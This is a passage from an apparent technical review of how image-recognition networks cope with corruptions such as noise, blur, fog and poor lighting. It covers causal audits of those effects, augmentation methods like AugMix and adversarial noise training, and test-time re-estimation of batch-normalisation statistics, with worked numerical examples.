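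The raw difference between high-ISO and low-ISO pictures is −21 points (67% against 88%), but light confounds it, as it did for exposure time in the dusk example. To remove the confounding, the auditor uses the graph to find an adjustment set W, the variables to hold fixed in the comparison. If the graph contains no unobserved variables, the direct causes of V are enough, according to *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the field. More generally, W must block every path between V and the outcome that begins with an arrow into V, and it must not contain anything that V affects. This is the backdoor criterion. When W meets it,

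E[M | do(V = v)] = Σ_w P(W = w) · E[M | V = v, W = w].

The adjustment set for ISO contains only light. Accuracy would be 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 65% = 75% if every picture had high ISO and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% if every picture had low ISO. The ACE is therefore −5 percentage points.

With many factors and values, some combinations occur too rarely for a table of averages. Drenkow and colleagues instead fit one model, μ̂(w, v), that predicts from the factors alone whether the network will be right. They use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The auditor then makes two predictions for each of the n photographs, changing V but keeping that photograph's own values of W, and averages the differences:

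estimated ACE = (1/n) Σᵢ [μ̂(wᵢ, v′) − μ̂(wᵢ, v)].

In the example, both predictions for a bright scene come from the bright rows of the table, and both predictions for a dark scene come from the dark rows. The difference is −5 points in both cases, so the average is also −5 points.

For the effect of light, the adjustment set is empty because nothing in the graph causes light, so the raw comparison is correct. Accuracy is 89.5% in bright scenes and 65.5% in dark ones, an effect of −24 points. Adjusting for ISO would give −20 points, which leaves out the 4 points lost because darkness makes the camera raise the ISO more often.

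Adjustment also makes the estimate less precise. Only 50 of the bright pictures have high ISO and only 50 of the dark ones have low ISO, so the estimate of −5 points has a standard error of about 4 points. With 50,000 photographs, the standard error would be about 0.6. If the camera used high ISO in every dark scene and never in a bright one, the auditor could not separate the two effects with any number of photographs. A random forest would still return a figure, so the auditor has to check that the data include both high and low ISO in both bright and dark scenes.

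### Tests in ten simulated domains

To test the estimates, Drenkow and colleagues needed images for which they knew the true effects, so they created ten simulated domains, each with its own random causal graph. Each domain has five corruptions from a list of ten, and each pair has a 50% chance of being joined by an arrow. Each corruption has severity 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities that depend on its direct causes. A program draws the severities for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and applies the corruptions, following the arrows from cause to effect.

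The true effect of each corruption on accuracy was measured by intervening on one corruption at a time. Its severity was set to 0 for every image and then to 1, with the other severities redrawn and the images corrupted again. The audit had to estimate the change in accuracy between the two settings from only the original corrupted images and their severities.

The average error was 0.76 points for ResNet-50, 0.79 for Swin-B and 0.91 for ConvNeXt-B. These errors are small compared with the effects, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 8.8 points on average. The largest error for any network and corruption was 2.9 points. In 26 of the 30 combinations of network and domain, the corruption estimated to be the most harmful was in fact the most harmful.

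Those results assume that the auditor knows the right graph, so Drenkow and colleagues repeated the audit with wrong ones. Adding up to four false arrows raised the average error by at most 0.04 points. This is unsurprising because an adjustment set that meets the backdoor criterion in a graph with extra arrows also meets it in the true graph, so the unnecessary variables only make the estimate noisier. A missing arrow can be worse because the auditor may fail to adjust for a confounder. Deleting up to four arrows raised the average error by about 0.4 points, and by 1.6 points for ConvNeXt-B in the worst domain.

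Drenkow and colleagues conclude that the audit remains accurate despite mistakes in the graph. The results could also mean that these domains contained little confounding. A graph has five arrows between corruptions on average, so deleting four removes most of what the audit has to correct for, yet the average error stayed below 1.4 points. In the ISO example, by contrast, omitting the one arrow from light to ISO changes the estimate from −5 to −21. The published results do not include unadjusted differences, so they do not show how much the adjustment improved the estimates. The tests also did not cover reversed arrows or a cause missing from the graph.

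### Impulse noise, alone and in combination

Impulse noise at severity 1 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it is the only corruption. In two of the simulated domains, the same noise lowers it by only 7.0 and 12.4 points. Drenkow and colleagues take such differences as evidence that testing corruptions one at a time may not predict how a network behaves in more complex conditions.

Part of the difference may be a floor effect, since a network cannot lose accuracy on images it already gets wrong. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, but its average accuracy in these two domains is 39.8% and 33.4%. A rough check is to assume that impulse noise always removes the same share of correct answers. When it is the only corruption, it removes 29.1/76.1, or 38%, of ResNet-50's correct answers. The "expected" columns below multiply each network's share by its average accuracy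 in the domain. Domain A combines impulse noise with blur, shot noise, pixelation and altered colour saturation. Domain B combines it with low contrast, blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation.

| Network | Loss alone | Domain A, expected | Domain A, true | Domain B, expected | Domain B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.4 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
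| Swin-B | 10.8 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 9.9 |

The expected losses are probably slight underestimates, because they start from the average accuracy for the domain. They should start from the accuracy without impulse noise, which is likely higher.

For ResNet-50 in Domain B, the lower starting accuracy is enough to explain the smaller loss. In Domain A, it explains a reduction from 29.1 to about 15 points, but the true loss is less than half of that, probably partly because pixelation comes after the noise in this domain and averages some of it away. For ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B in Domain B, the loss is larger than expected, so combining corruptions does not always soften their effects. This is clearer for low contrast, which lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 14.1 points alone and by 27.2 in Domain B. A floor effect cannot produce this increase. Noise may do more damage after the contrast has dropped,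 and the ACE of low contrast also includes the effects of any corruptions it causes.

Comparing losses in percentage points can be misleading when networks start from different accuracies. In Domain B, impulse noise lowers the accuracy of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B by almost the same number of points, but ResNet-50 starts from a far lower accuracy, so it loses a larger share of its correct answers.

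Drenkow and colleagues also audited object-outlining methods on scenes from Blender, a 3D graphics program, using a graph similar to the one for the dusk photograph. GNM and SPAIR had almost the same average overlap score (0.578 and 0.575), but changing the light altered GNM's score by 12.7 points and SPAIR's by only 3.1. In RobustCLEVR, it was SPAIR that performed badly when brightness curves were altered. Changing the light in a scene and changing the brightness of a finished picture are different interventions, so a network can be robust to one and not the other. However, the two studies also applied changes of different strengths, and there are no published true effects to check the audit's estimates for these scenes against.

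The audit did not show clear differences between the networks in every task. For optical flow, which means estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames, defocus and noise did much more harm than the other factors, and their effects were almost identical for all three networks.

### Unobserved causes and missing metadata

In ordinary photography, unlike in the ten domains, the severity of a corruption often depends on what the picture shows. Photographers raise the ISO for birds in flight to allow a fast shutter, and birds may be harder to identify than buildings at any ISO. If so, the kind of object affects both the ISO and the accuracy, and adjusting for light does not remove this confounding. An auditor with labelled images can also adjust for the object's class, but its speed or distance is usually not recorded.

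The camera model is another possible confounder. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) found that the camera model and JPEG compression affect which images a network represents as similar, apart from what the images show. Different cameras also use different settings in the same light. In an audit that pools photographs from many cameras, a difference between cameras could therefore be mistaken for an effect of ISO or exposure time.

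Selection can bias the estimate even if the graph includes every cause of the image. Suppose the makers of a dataset discard blurred pictures. The long exposures that remain will mostly show objects that stood still, so a long exposure will appear not to lower accuracy. Inclusion in the dataset depends on both exposure time and the object's speed, which makes it a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Keeping only the sharp pictures makes these two causes appear related even if they are independent among all the pictures taken.

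The most immediate obstacle is missing data. Cameras usually store the exposure time, ISO and aperture in the image file as EXIF tags, but public datasets often lack them because of privacy concerns, storage limits or the way the images were collected. Many datasets also exclude photographs taken in difficult conditions. Drenkow and colleagues cite these gaps as their reason for using only simulated images. Even complete EXIF tags would not record fog or rain, so an audit of weather would need another source, such as a nearby weather station.

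### Photographs taken under controlled camera settings

Some researchers avoid the metadata problem by choosing the camera settings themselves. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For each of the 1,000 test pictures under each lighting condition, it includes five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, one for each combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures.

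This design removes the confounding in the ISO example because the camera uses each ISO equally often in light and dark, and for every picture. The difference in average accuracy between two ISOs then gives the effect of ISO over this grid of settings, without adjustment.

The settings made a large difference to accuracy:

| Network | Original images | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual settings |
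|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 with the best camera settings was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. The figures in the last column are optimistic because Baek and colleagues used the test results to choose the best settings.

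The effect of light depended on the camera settings. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, but by as much as 18.2 points at one manual setting. An ACE averages over such differences, so its value depends on how often each setting occurs. Changing the shutter speed in ImageNet-ES leaves the ISO unchanged, whereas an automatic camera would adjust the ISO to compensate. To estimate the effect in normal use, an auditor would have to weight the 27 combinations of settings by how often a camera chooses each in that light.

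Photographing a picture on a screen also avoids some of the trade-offs of photographing a real scene. Nothing in the picture moves, so a slow shutter brightens the photograph without adding motion blur. The picture is flat, so a wide aperture does not blur the background. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen emits its own light and so may not reproduce how light falls on solid objects. They suggest using printed photographs or real objects instead.

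*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) followed the first suggestion with ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs of printed pictures. It has the same 27 manual settings but six lighting conditions instead of two, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). The dataset was built to test Lens, a method that takes several exposures and keeps the one on which the network is most confident.

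A re-test suggests that the printing matters as much as the camera. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways, varying the print size and the zoom. These are the accuracies, averaged over 12 versions of common networks:

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Average of 27 manual settings |
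|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 37.4% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 56.4% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 58.9% |
| Original ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% | 19.8% |

With automatic exposure, printing a typical picture about 13 centimetres wide instead of 2 raised accuracy by 32 points, and all 12 networks improved. Lens was 21 points more accurate than automatic exposure on the original photographs, but this advantage disappeared in all four new set-ups. Automatic exposure was also more accurate than Lens on four real objects under three lighting conditions, at 62.5% against 51.4%, but this comparison covers only 12 cases.

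Yuan and colleagues suggest several explanations for why automatic exposure did poorly on the original photographs. One is that the camera set its exposure for the white page around a small print, which left the print too dark. They cannot test this because the uncropped photographs are not public. Until someone tests it, the low accuracy of automatic exposure on ImageNet-ES-Diverse should not be treated as a general property of cameras. Print size and framing also affect accuracy, so they belong in an auditor's causal graph.

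ImageNet-ES could still be used to test the audit on real photographs. An auditor could select mostly high-ISO pictures from the sessions with the lamps off and mostly low-ISO pictures from those with the lamps on, to imitate what an automatic camera might produce. The auditor would then estimate the effect of ISO from this biased selection and compare it with the effect in the full dataset. Neither Drenkow and colleagues nor Baek and colleagues report such a comparison. The comparison would show whether the adjustment works with real sensor noise, but not whether people can draw the right graph for photographs taken in ordinary use, because the auditor would know the graph in advance.

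## Training networks to withstand corruptions

An engineer who knows which corruptions do the most harm can change the camera or the network. The usual way to change the network is data augmentation, training it on altered copies of the images with their original labels. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed several influential augmentation methods for handling corruptions. Large pretrained networks now get the best scores, but the older methods are still the clearest evidence of what training can and cannot do.

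### Training on noise

Let f_θ be a network with parameters θ. Noise training looks for the parameters that achieve

min_θ E_(x,y) E_δ [L(f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y)], with δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained ResNet-50 and left half of each batch clean to protect ordinary accuracy. Of the noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the range of pixel values, worked best. Earlier studies had found that training on noise improved robustness to other corruptions little or not at all, but one had used far stronger noise and another had added noise to every image.

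Adversarial noise training replaces the Gaussian noise with the most harmful noise that a second network, the generator, can find:

min_θ max_φ E_(x,y) E_δ~p_φ [L(f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y)], with ‖δ‖₂ = ε.

The generator has parameters φ, and p_φ is the distribution of the noise it produces. The fixed length ε stops it from simply making the noise stronger. Training alternates between the two networks:

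1. The generator turns random numbers into noise and changes φ to raise the classifier's loss.
2. The classifier changes θ to lower its loss on a batch that is 50% clean, 30% altered with the current noise and 20% altered with noise from earlier in training.
3. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one is stuck on a single pattern.

Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by about two points when the earlier noise was left out. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the generator produces noise without access to the image it will be added to. In the simplest version, the noise in each pixel is also independent of the noise in neighbouring pixels. A variant allows noise patterns of up to 3 × 3 pixels, to resemble rain or snow.

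The table compares these methods on ResNet-50. The accuracies on the three noise corruptions follow from the other two ImageNet-C columns.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C, all 15 | Three noise types | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 59% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise, 3 × 3 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 64% | 47.0% |
| Stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 40% | 46.6% |
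| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 40% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 61% | 50.6% |

Adversarial noise training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.4% and left clean accuracy at 76.1%. Training with plain Gaussian noise came within a percentage point of that accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial noise did better only on the noise corruptions, and the two methods performed equally on the other twelve types.

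### AugMix

AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes training images more varied through simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of brightness levels (posterising). It leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, including noise, blur and changes of contrast and brightness.

For each training image, the program builds three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations and applies each chain to a separate copy. It then draws three random weights that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution, and uses them to average the copies. Finally, it draws a number m between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution, and blends the average with the original:

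x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

Suppose the first chain rotates the image, the second shifts and posterises it, and the third applies three operations. One pixel has the value 0.80 in the original and 0.40, 0.70 and 0.20 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.45. If m = 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.66. A long chain alone can make an image unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result close to the original.

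The program repeats this to get a second mixed version, and the network classifies all three images. The training loss adds a penalty for disagreement, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to the usual loss on the original:

L(p, y) + λ·JS(p; p₁; p₂), with JS = ⅓(KL[p‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]).

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the three images, M is their average, and KL[p‖M] = Σ p ln(p/M), summed over the classes. Suppose there are only two classes, "dog" and "cat", and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.7 and 0.5 on the mixed versions. M is then 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and their average, 0.068, is the penalty before multiplying by λ. The penalty would be zero if the three predictions agreed, so it trains the network to ignore the alterations, even when its top answer is already right.

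AugMix lowered the average error of four architectures on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%. On ImageNet-C, it beat noise training on corruptions other than noise, as the table shows, and it also improved clean accuracy.

### DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment

DeepAugment produces its alterations with neural networks that normally return a slightly changed copy of an image, for example at a higher resolution. It disturbs the weights and internal signals of such a network according to hand-written rules, and the output comes out distorted. AdversarialAugment replaces the rules with a search. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, look for the change δ to the weights φ of an image-to-image network c that most increases the classifier's loss:

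min_θ E_(x,y) [max_δ L(f_θ(c_(φ+δ)(x)), y)],

where the change to each layer may be no larger than a fraction ν of that layer's weights. A check on structural similarity (SSIM) rejects images that have become too distorted to use.

The methods work best together. On ImageNet at a reduced resolution, ordinary training of a ResNet-50 gave an mCE of 82.4. AugMix with DeepAugment lowered this to 70.1, and adding AdversarialAugment lowered it to 62.9. But clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 69.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, fell by a similar amount. AdversarialAugment on its own had a higher mCE than DeepAugment, and training with the search requires much more computation.

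### Corruptions that resemble the augmentations

AugMix excludes the exact corruptions in ImageNet-C, but its training images can still look like images with those corruptions. Rusak and colleagues noticed, for instance, that posterising resembles JPEG compression. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested how much such resemblances matter.

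They describe an alteration t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a trained network:

f(t) = E_x [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)],

where f̂(x) is the layer's response to image x. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest of 100,000 randomly drawn augmentations:

d = min_a ‖f(a) − E_c[f(c)]‖.

Mintun and colleagues use the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a few similar training examples can be enough to make a network robust to a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

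In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the training augmentations to the corruption exceeded 0.6, so networks did better on corruptions that resembled their training images. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Training with sideways shifts brought the augmentations closer to motion blur, which looks like overlaid shifted copies of a picture. Solarising, which inserts bright pixels, brought them closer to impulse noise but not to blur. Because the researchers chose every subset themselves, these results are stronger evidence than a comparison of networks that happened to differ in their training.

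Mintun and colleagues used this finding to build ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten corruptions chosen to be far from those of ImageNet-C by this measure. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it than on ImageNet-C, though some still beat ordinary training.

Newer measurements are less clear-cut. *Suppress and Diversify* reports results on both benchmarks for ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways:

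| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4% | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |

AutoAugment and TrivialAugment, which apply randomly chosen operations to each image, helped less on ImageNet-C̄. Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels, helped more there (8.0 points against 5.0). AugMix also helped slightly more there, but the version tested was much weaker than the original, probably because it came from a standard software library and lacked the consistency loss. The result is therefore poor evidence about the full method.

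Robustness can also transfer to corruptions that are absent from the training data. Training on noise raised accuracy on the twelve corruptions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1%. This is compatible with the similarity finding, because two corruptions can affect a network in similar ways without looking alike to a person. For example, noise, blur and pixelation all obscure fine detail. The 3 × 3 version of adversarial noise did better on snow than the version with independent pixels, as one would expect if resemblance matters.

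Robustness to one corruption still does not transfer reliably to others. In their 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a corruption preserved accuracy on that corruption but lowered it on others. Training on noise, for example, can lower accuracy on fog, so a network trained on noise is worth testing on fog as well.

### What replaced these methods

Some later techniques for ResNet-50 have better published scores. Wang and colleagues list an mCE of 57.5 for PRIME, which makes its random alterations as varied as possible, and 47.9 for RoHL, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring responses in the first layer. That penalty may explain little of RoHL's score, because *Suppress and Diversify* found that a method of this type added only 0.6 points of accuracy.

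The collected scores also need checking before they are used to rank methods. The list gives an mCE of 58.1 for BlurPool, which smooths a network's internal signals before reducing their resolution. Rusak and colleagues measured 41.4% accuracy for BlurPool, an error rate of 58.6%, which would correspond to an mCE of roughly 74. The 58.1 was therefore probably a plain error rate.

General training recipes now outperform many specialised methods. The recipe in the last row of the table above combines TrivialAugment, Mixup, random erasing and other standard techniques, and trains for 600 passes through the data instead of 90. It lowered the mCE by 10 points on ImageNet-C and by 13 on ImageNet-C̄, so its benefit is not limited to corruptions like those in the older benchmark. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the longer training.

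Pretraining has improved robustness even more, as DINOv3's low mCE shows. Such systems still use augmentation, but they no longer need a separate method aimed at ImageNet-C.

### Architecture, size, data and objective

Large pretrained networks differ from a 2019 ResNet-50 in several ways at once, but some comparisons hold the training data and recipe fixed. *Suppress and Diversify* reports results for networks trained only on ImageNet with the modern recipe. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 66.5, and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network of similar size, had 60.9. The larger ConvNeXt-base had 53.6. Architecture and size can therefore each reduce the error without additional images.

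It is less clear which part of an architecture makes a network robust. Drenkow and colleagues found no clear direction among the designs in their review, apart from a minor theme of relying less on high frequencies. One of these designs, VOneNet, begins with fixed filters modelled on the early visual system of primates, but its accuracy was still 31.7 points lower on ImageNet-C than on clean images. Transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image, did well in tests by Wang and colleagues, where MaxViT-B outperformed a slightly larger convolutional network, ResNeXt-101. However, the studies in their survey have conflicting results on whether attention itself improves robustness. Convolutional networks also became more robust when they divided the image into patches as transformers do, so the benefit may come partly from features other than attention.

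Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate size from data statistically. They tested 36 models on six kinds of altered image, including ImageNet-C, artistic renditions and pictures partly covered by geometric masks. Their measure A is the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. Considered separately, a tenfold increase in training images went with a drop of 3.2 points in A, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of 13.4. Since larger models usually have more training data, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

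A = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

For models of the same size, ten times more images now predicts an improvement of less than half a point.

The formula may understate the benefit of more data because it leaves out differences in the 36 models' architecture, training objective and data quality. DINOv2's largest version had the lowest A, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The best SigLIP models nearly matched it but used about 155 times as many images. A few such cases can hide the benefit of extra images of the same quality. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. Results from the six tests may also not hold for blur and fog, since ImageNet-C makes up only a sixth of the average.

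The effect of the training objective is also hard to isolate, because the models differed in how much data they were trained on. The average A was 34.3% for models trained on labels, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 27.9% for models trained to match images with text. The models trained on labels had at most 14 million training images, while those trained to match images with text had at least 400 million.

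Wang and colleagues found that a BiT-50 network trained to imitate a larger network was more robust than either a BiT-50 or larger BiT networks that had gone through ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. Extra data had a mixed effect in the same tests. The ViT-B network was most robust after training on the largest collection, which included two billion web images, but the larger ViT-L did best with a collection based on 400 million. Any benefit from web data may come partly from blurred and noisy pictures already in the collection.

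### Suppress and Diversify

A method from 2026 tries to improve robustness by choosing better filters for the first stage of the network. *Suppress and Diversify* starts from the observation that some internal responses change much less than others when the image is corrupted. It measures this by comparing the change in a response z with the change in the image x:

D = ‖z − z′‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where z′ and x′ are the corrupted versions. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable responses fell from layer to layer. The researchers then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the first-stage responses and retrained a final layer on clean images. The robustness gap was smaller when they kept the stable half. The gap would also shrink if this lowered clean accuracy, so it is incomplete evidence that the stable responses are better for recognition.

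The training method works in four steps:

1. After each of the first five passes through the training data, compare the first-stage responses to clean images with those to copies with altered contrast and added noise.
2. Keep the set of filters with the best score, which combines stability with a bonus for later passes, when the filters have learned to distinguish more.
3. Discard the less stable half of these filters and replace them with rearranged copies of the rest, made by shuffling channels and then flipping or transposing the filters.
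4. Freeze the result and train the remaining layers as usual.

This adds about 0.01% to the time of each pass that includes the comparison, and nothing when the network is in use. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. For the ConvNeXt-base network trained with the modern recipe, mCE fell from 53.6 to 50.7.

Selecting stable filters accounts for only part of the gain. In tests on ResNet-18, selection alone raised accuracy from 32.9% to 33.5%, and the rearranged copies brought it to 34.8%. Adding random noise to the filters worked about as well as flipping them. Results from eight training runs ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

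Across the 28 ImageNet comparisons in *Suppress and Diversify*, the method lowered mCE on ImageNet-C every time, by 3.3 points on average. On ImageNet-C̄, mCE fell by only 0.7 points on average and rose in ten comparisons, including the one that added the method to AugMix. We would expect this gap from the similarity finding, because the method's selection step uses contrast and noise, which are both in ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 with the modern recipe improved greatly on noise and pixelation but got worse on fog, snow and brightness.

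Tests on driving scenes show a similar difference between simulated and real conditions. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Cityscapes-C adds simulated corruptions to street photographs, while ACDC contains photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow, and at night.

| Network | Change on Cityscapes-C | Change on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |
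| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |

The average gain was about 4 points on simulated corruptions and less than 1 on real ones. The corruptions may not account for the whole difference, because the two sets contain different photographs and night scenes are especially hard for all six networks. But a developer who chose Mask2Former for a road camera based on the simulated test would have expected far too large a gain.

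The same study compared other methods on ResNet-50. A 2024 technique that randomly rescales a network's weights during training reached 41.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Dynamic sparse training, which uses only a changing subset of the network's connections, scored 38.7%, slightly below ordinary training. Its inventors had presented it in 2025 as an "unexpected winner" for corruption robustness.

### Augmentation as a soft intervention

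In causal terms, augmentation resembles a soft intervention on the training data. Suppose e stands for a condition such as clear air or fog, p(e) is how often it occurs, and R(e) is the network's average loss under it. Ordinary training tries to lower Σ p(e)R(e), in which rare conditions count for little. A developer who adds fog to half the training images instead lowers

Σ p*(e)R*(e),

where p* is the chosen frequency and R* is the loss on simulated images.

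The difference between p* and p is deliberate, but R* may also differ from R, which is a risk. Simulated fog, for example, may lack real fog's dependence on distance and the headlights and camera adjustments that come with it. More simulated images make the estimate of R* more precise without bringing it closer to R. Most augmentations also alter finished photographs, so they intervene on the processing step even when they imitate weather or sensor effects. Some, such as posterising and solarising, do not imitate any particular natural condition.

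Calian and colleagues state what would be needed for a guarantee. Let α be the unknown distribution of corruptions in use and β the distribution in training. Their condition, corruption coverage, has two parts:

- Any set of corruptions W with α(W) > 0 must also have β(W) > 0.
- No corruption drawn from β may change the correct label.

The frequencies in α and β need not match. If the condition holds and some setting of the network's parameters classifies every image correctly, the error on real corruptions approaches zero as the training set grows, at least for idealised versions of DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment.

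The guarantee is weak in practice because it assumes unlimited data, and a finite training set may contain no examples of a rare corruption that β covers. Calian and colleagues checked coverage by adjusting the weights of two image-to-image networks until their outputs resembled the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The networks could imitate most of the corruptions well, but not brightness or snow. Suitable weights therefore exist for most of these corruptions, but the check does not show that training will often produce them. It also does not establish coverage of real weather, because the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are simulated.

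Adversarial methods fit the causal description less well. Unlike a natural corruption, the noise in adversarial noise training depends on the classifier's current parameters, as an attacker's sticker does. The method prepares a network for the worst noise within a limit, which may be quite different from the noise any camera produces.

Drenkow and colleagues warn that adding many rare corruptions to the training data creates a "false distribution shift", and recommend not exposing networks to such corruptions before the final test. This makes sense when the aim is to measure how well a network performs in conditions nobody anticipated. It is poor advice for a developer who knows that a road is often foggy, because withholding foggy pictures would make the network perform worse on that road.

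So far, researchers have mainly used the causal interpretation to describe methods developed for other reasons. Noise training and AugMix came before the 2021 review, and neither uses a causal graph. AdversarialAugment and *Suppress and Diversify* don't use one either, although the latter intervenes on a network's internal responses. The review itself proposes learning the inverse of a corruption, using it to restore the image and then classifying the result, but it reports no experiment. Related methods look for features that stay predictive across environments, but Wang and colleagues note that researchers seldom test these methods on corruptions.

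A causal model could still guide the choice of augmentations. A developer could estimate how often each condition occurs and how much it reduces accuracy, then generate more training images for the conditions with the largest expected loss of accuracy. To show that the causal model helps, the resulting network would have to be more accurate on real photographs than one trained with AugMix or a modern recipe using the same amount of compute. None of the methods described here has been tested this way.

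## Adapting to a corruption when the model is in use

Augmentation prepares a network for corruptions that its developer expected. Images from a camera on the road may still be corrupted in other ways, such as by wildfire smoke or a scratched lens, and the developer will have no labelled examples of these. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the images it receives in use, without labels. The simplest methods rescale the network's internal signals without modelling the corruption. Others are designed to undo the corruption or infer its cause.

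### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each internal feature z on a standard scale:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

The network learns the scale γ and the offset β. The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training images, so they fit badly once fog or noise has changed the distribution of the feature. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combined them with new estimates from n unlabelled images met in use:

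μ̄ = [N/(N + n)]μ_s + [n/(N + n)]μ_t

σ̄² = [N/(N + n)]σ_s² + [n/(N + n)]σ_t²

The subscript s marks the training statistics and t marks the new ones. The training statistics are weighted as if they came from N images, so setting N = 0 discards them.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and fog halves every value. An image with a clean value of 3 normalises to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. In fog its value is 1.5, and normalising with the clean statistics gives −0.5, as if the feature were weaker than average. The foggy images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and using these gives the correct value, (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1. Mixing the clean and foggy statistics with N = 8 and n = 32 gives a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.4. The normalised value is then 0.47, about two thirds of the way from −0.5 to 1.

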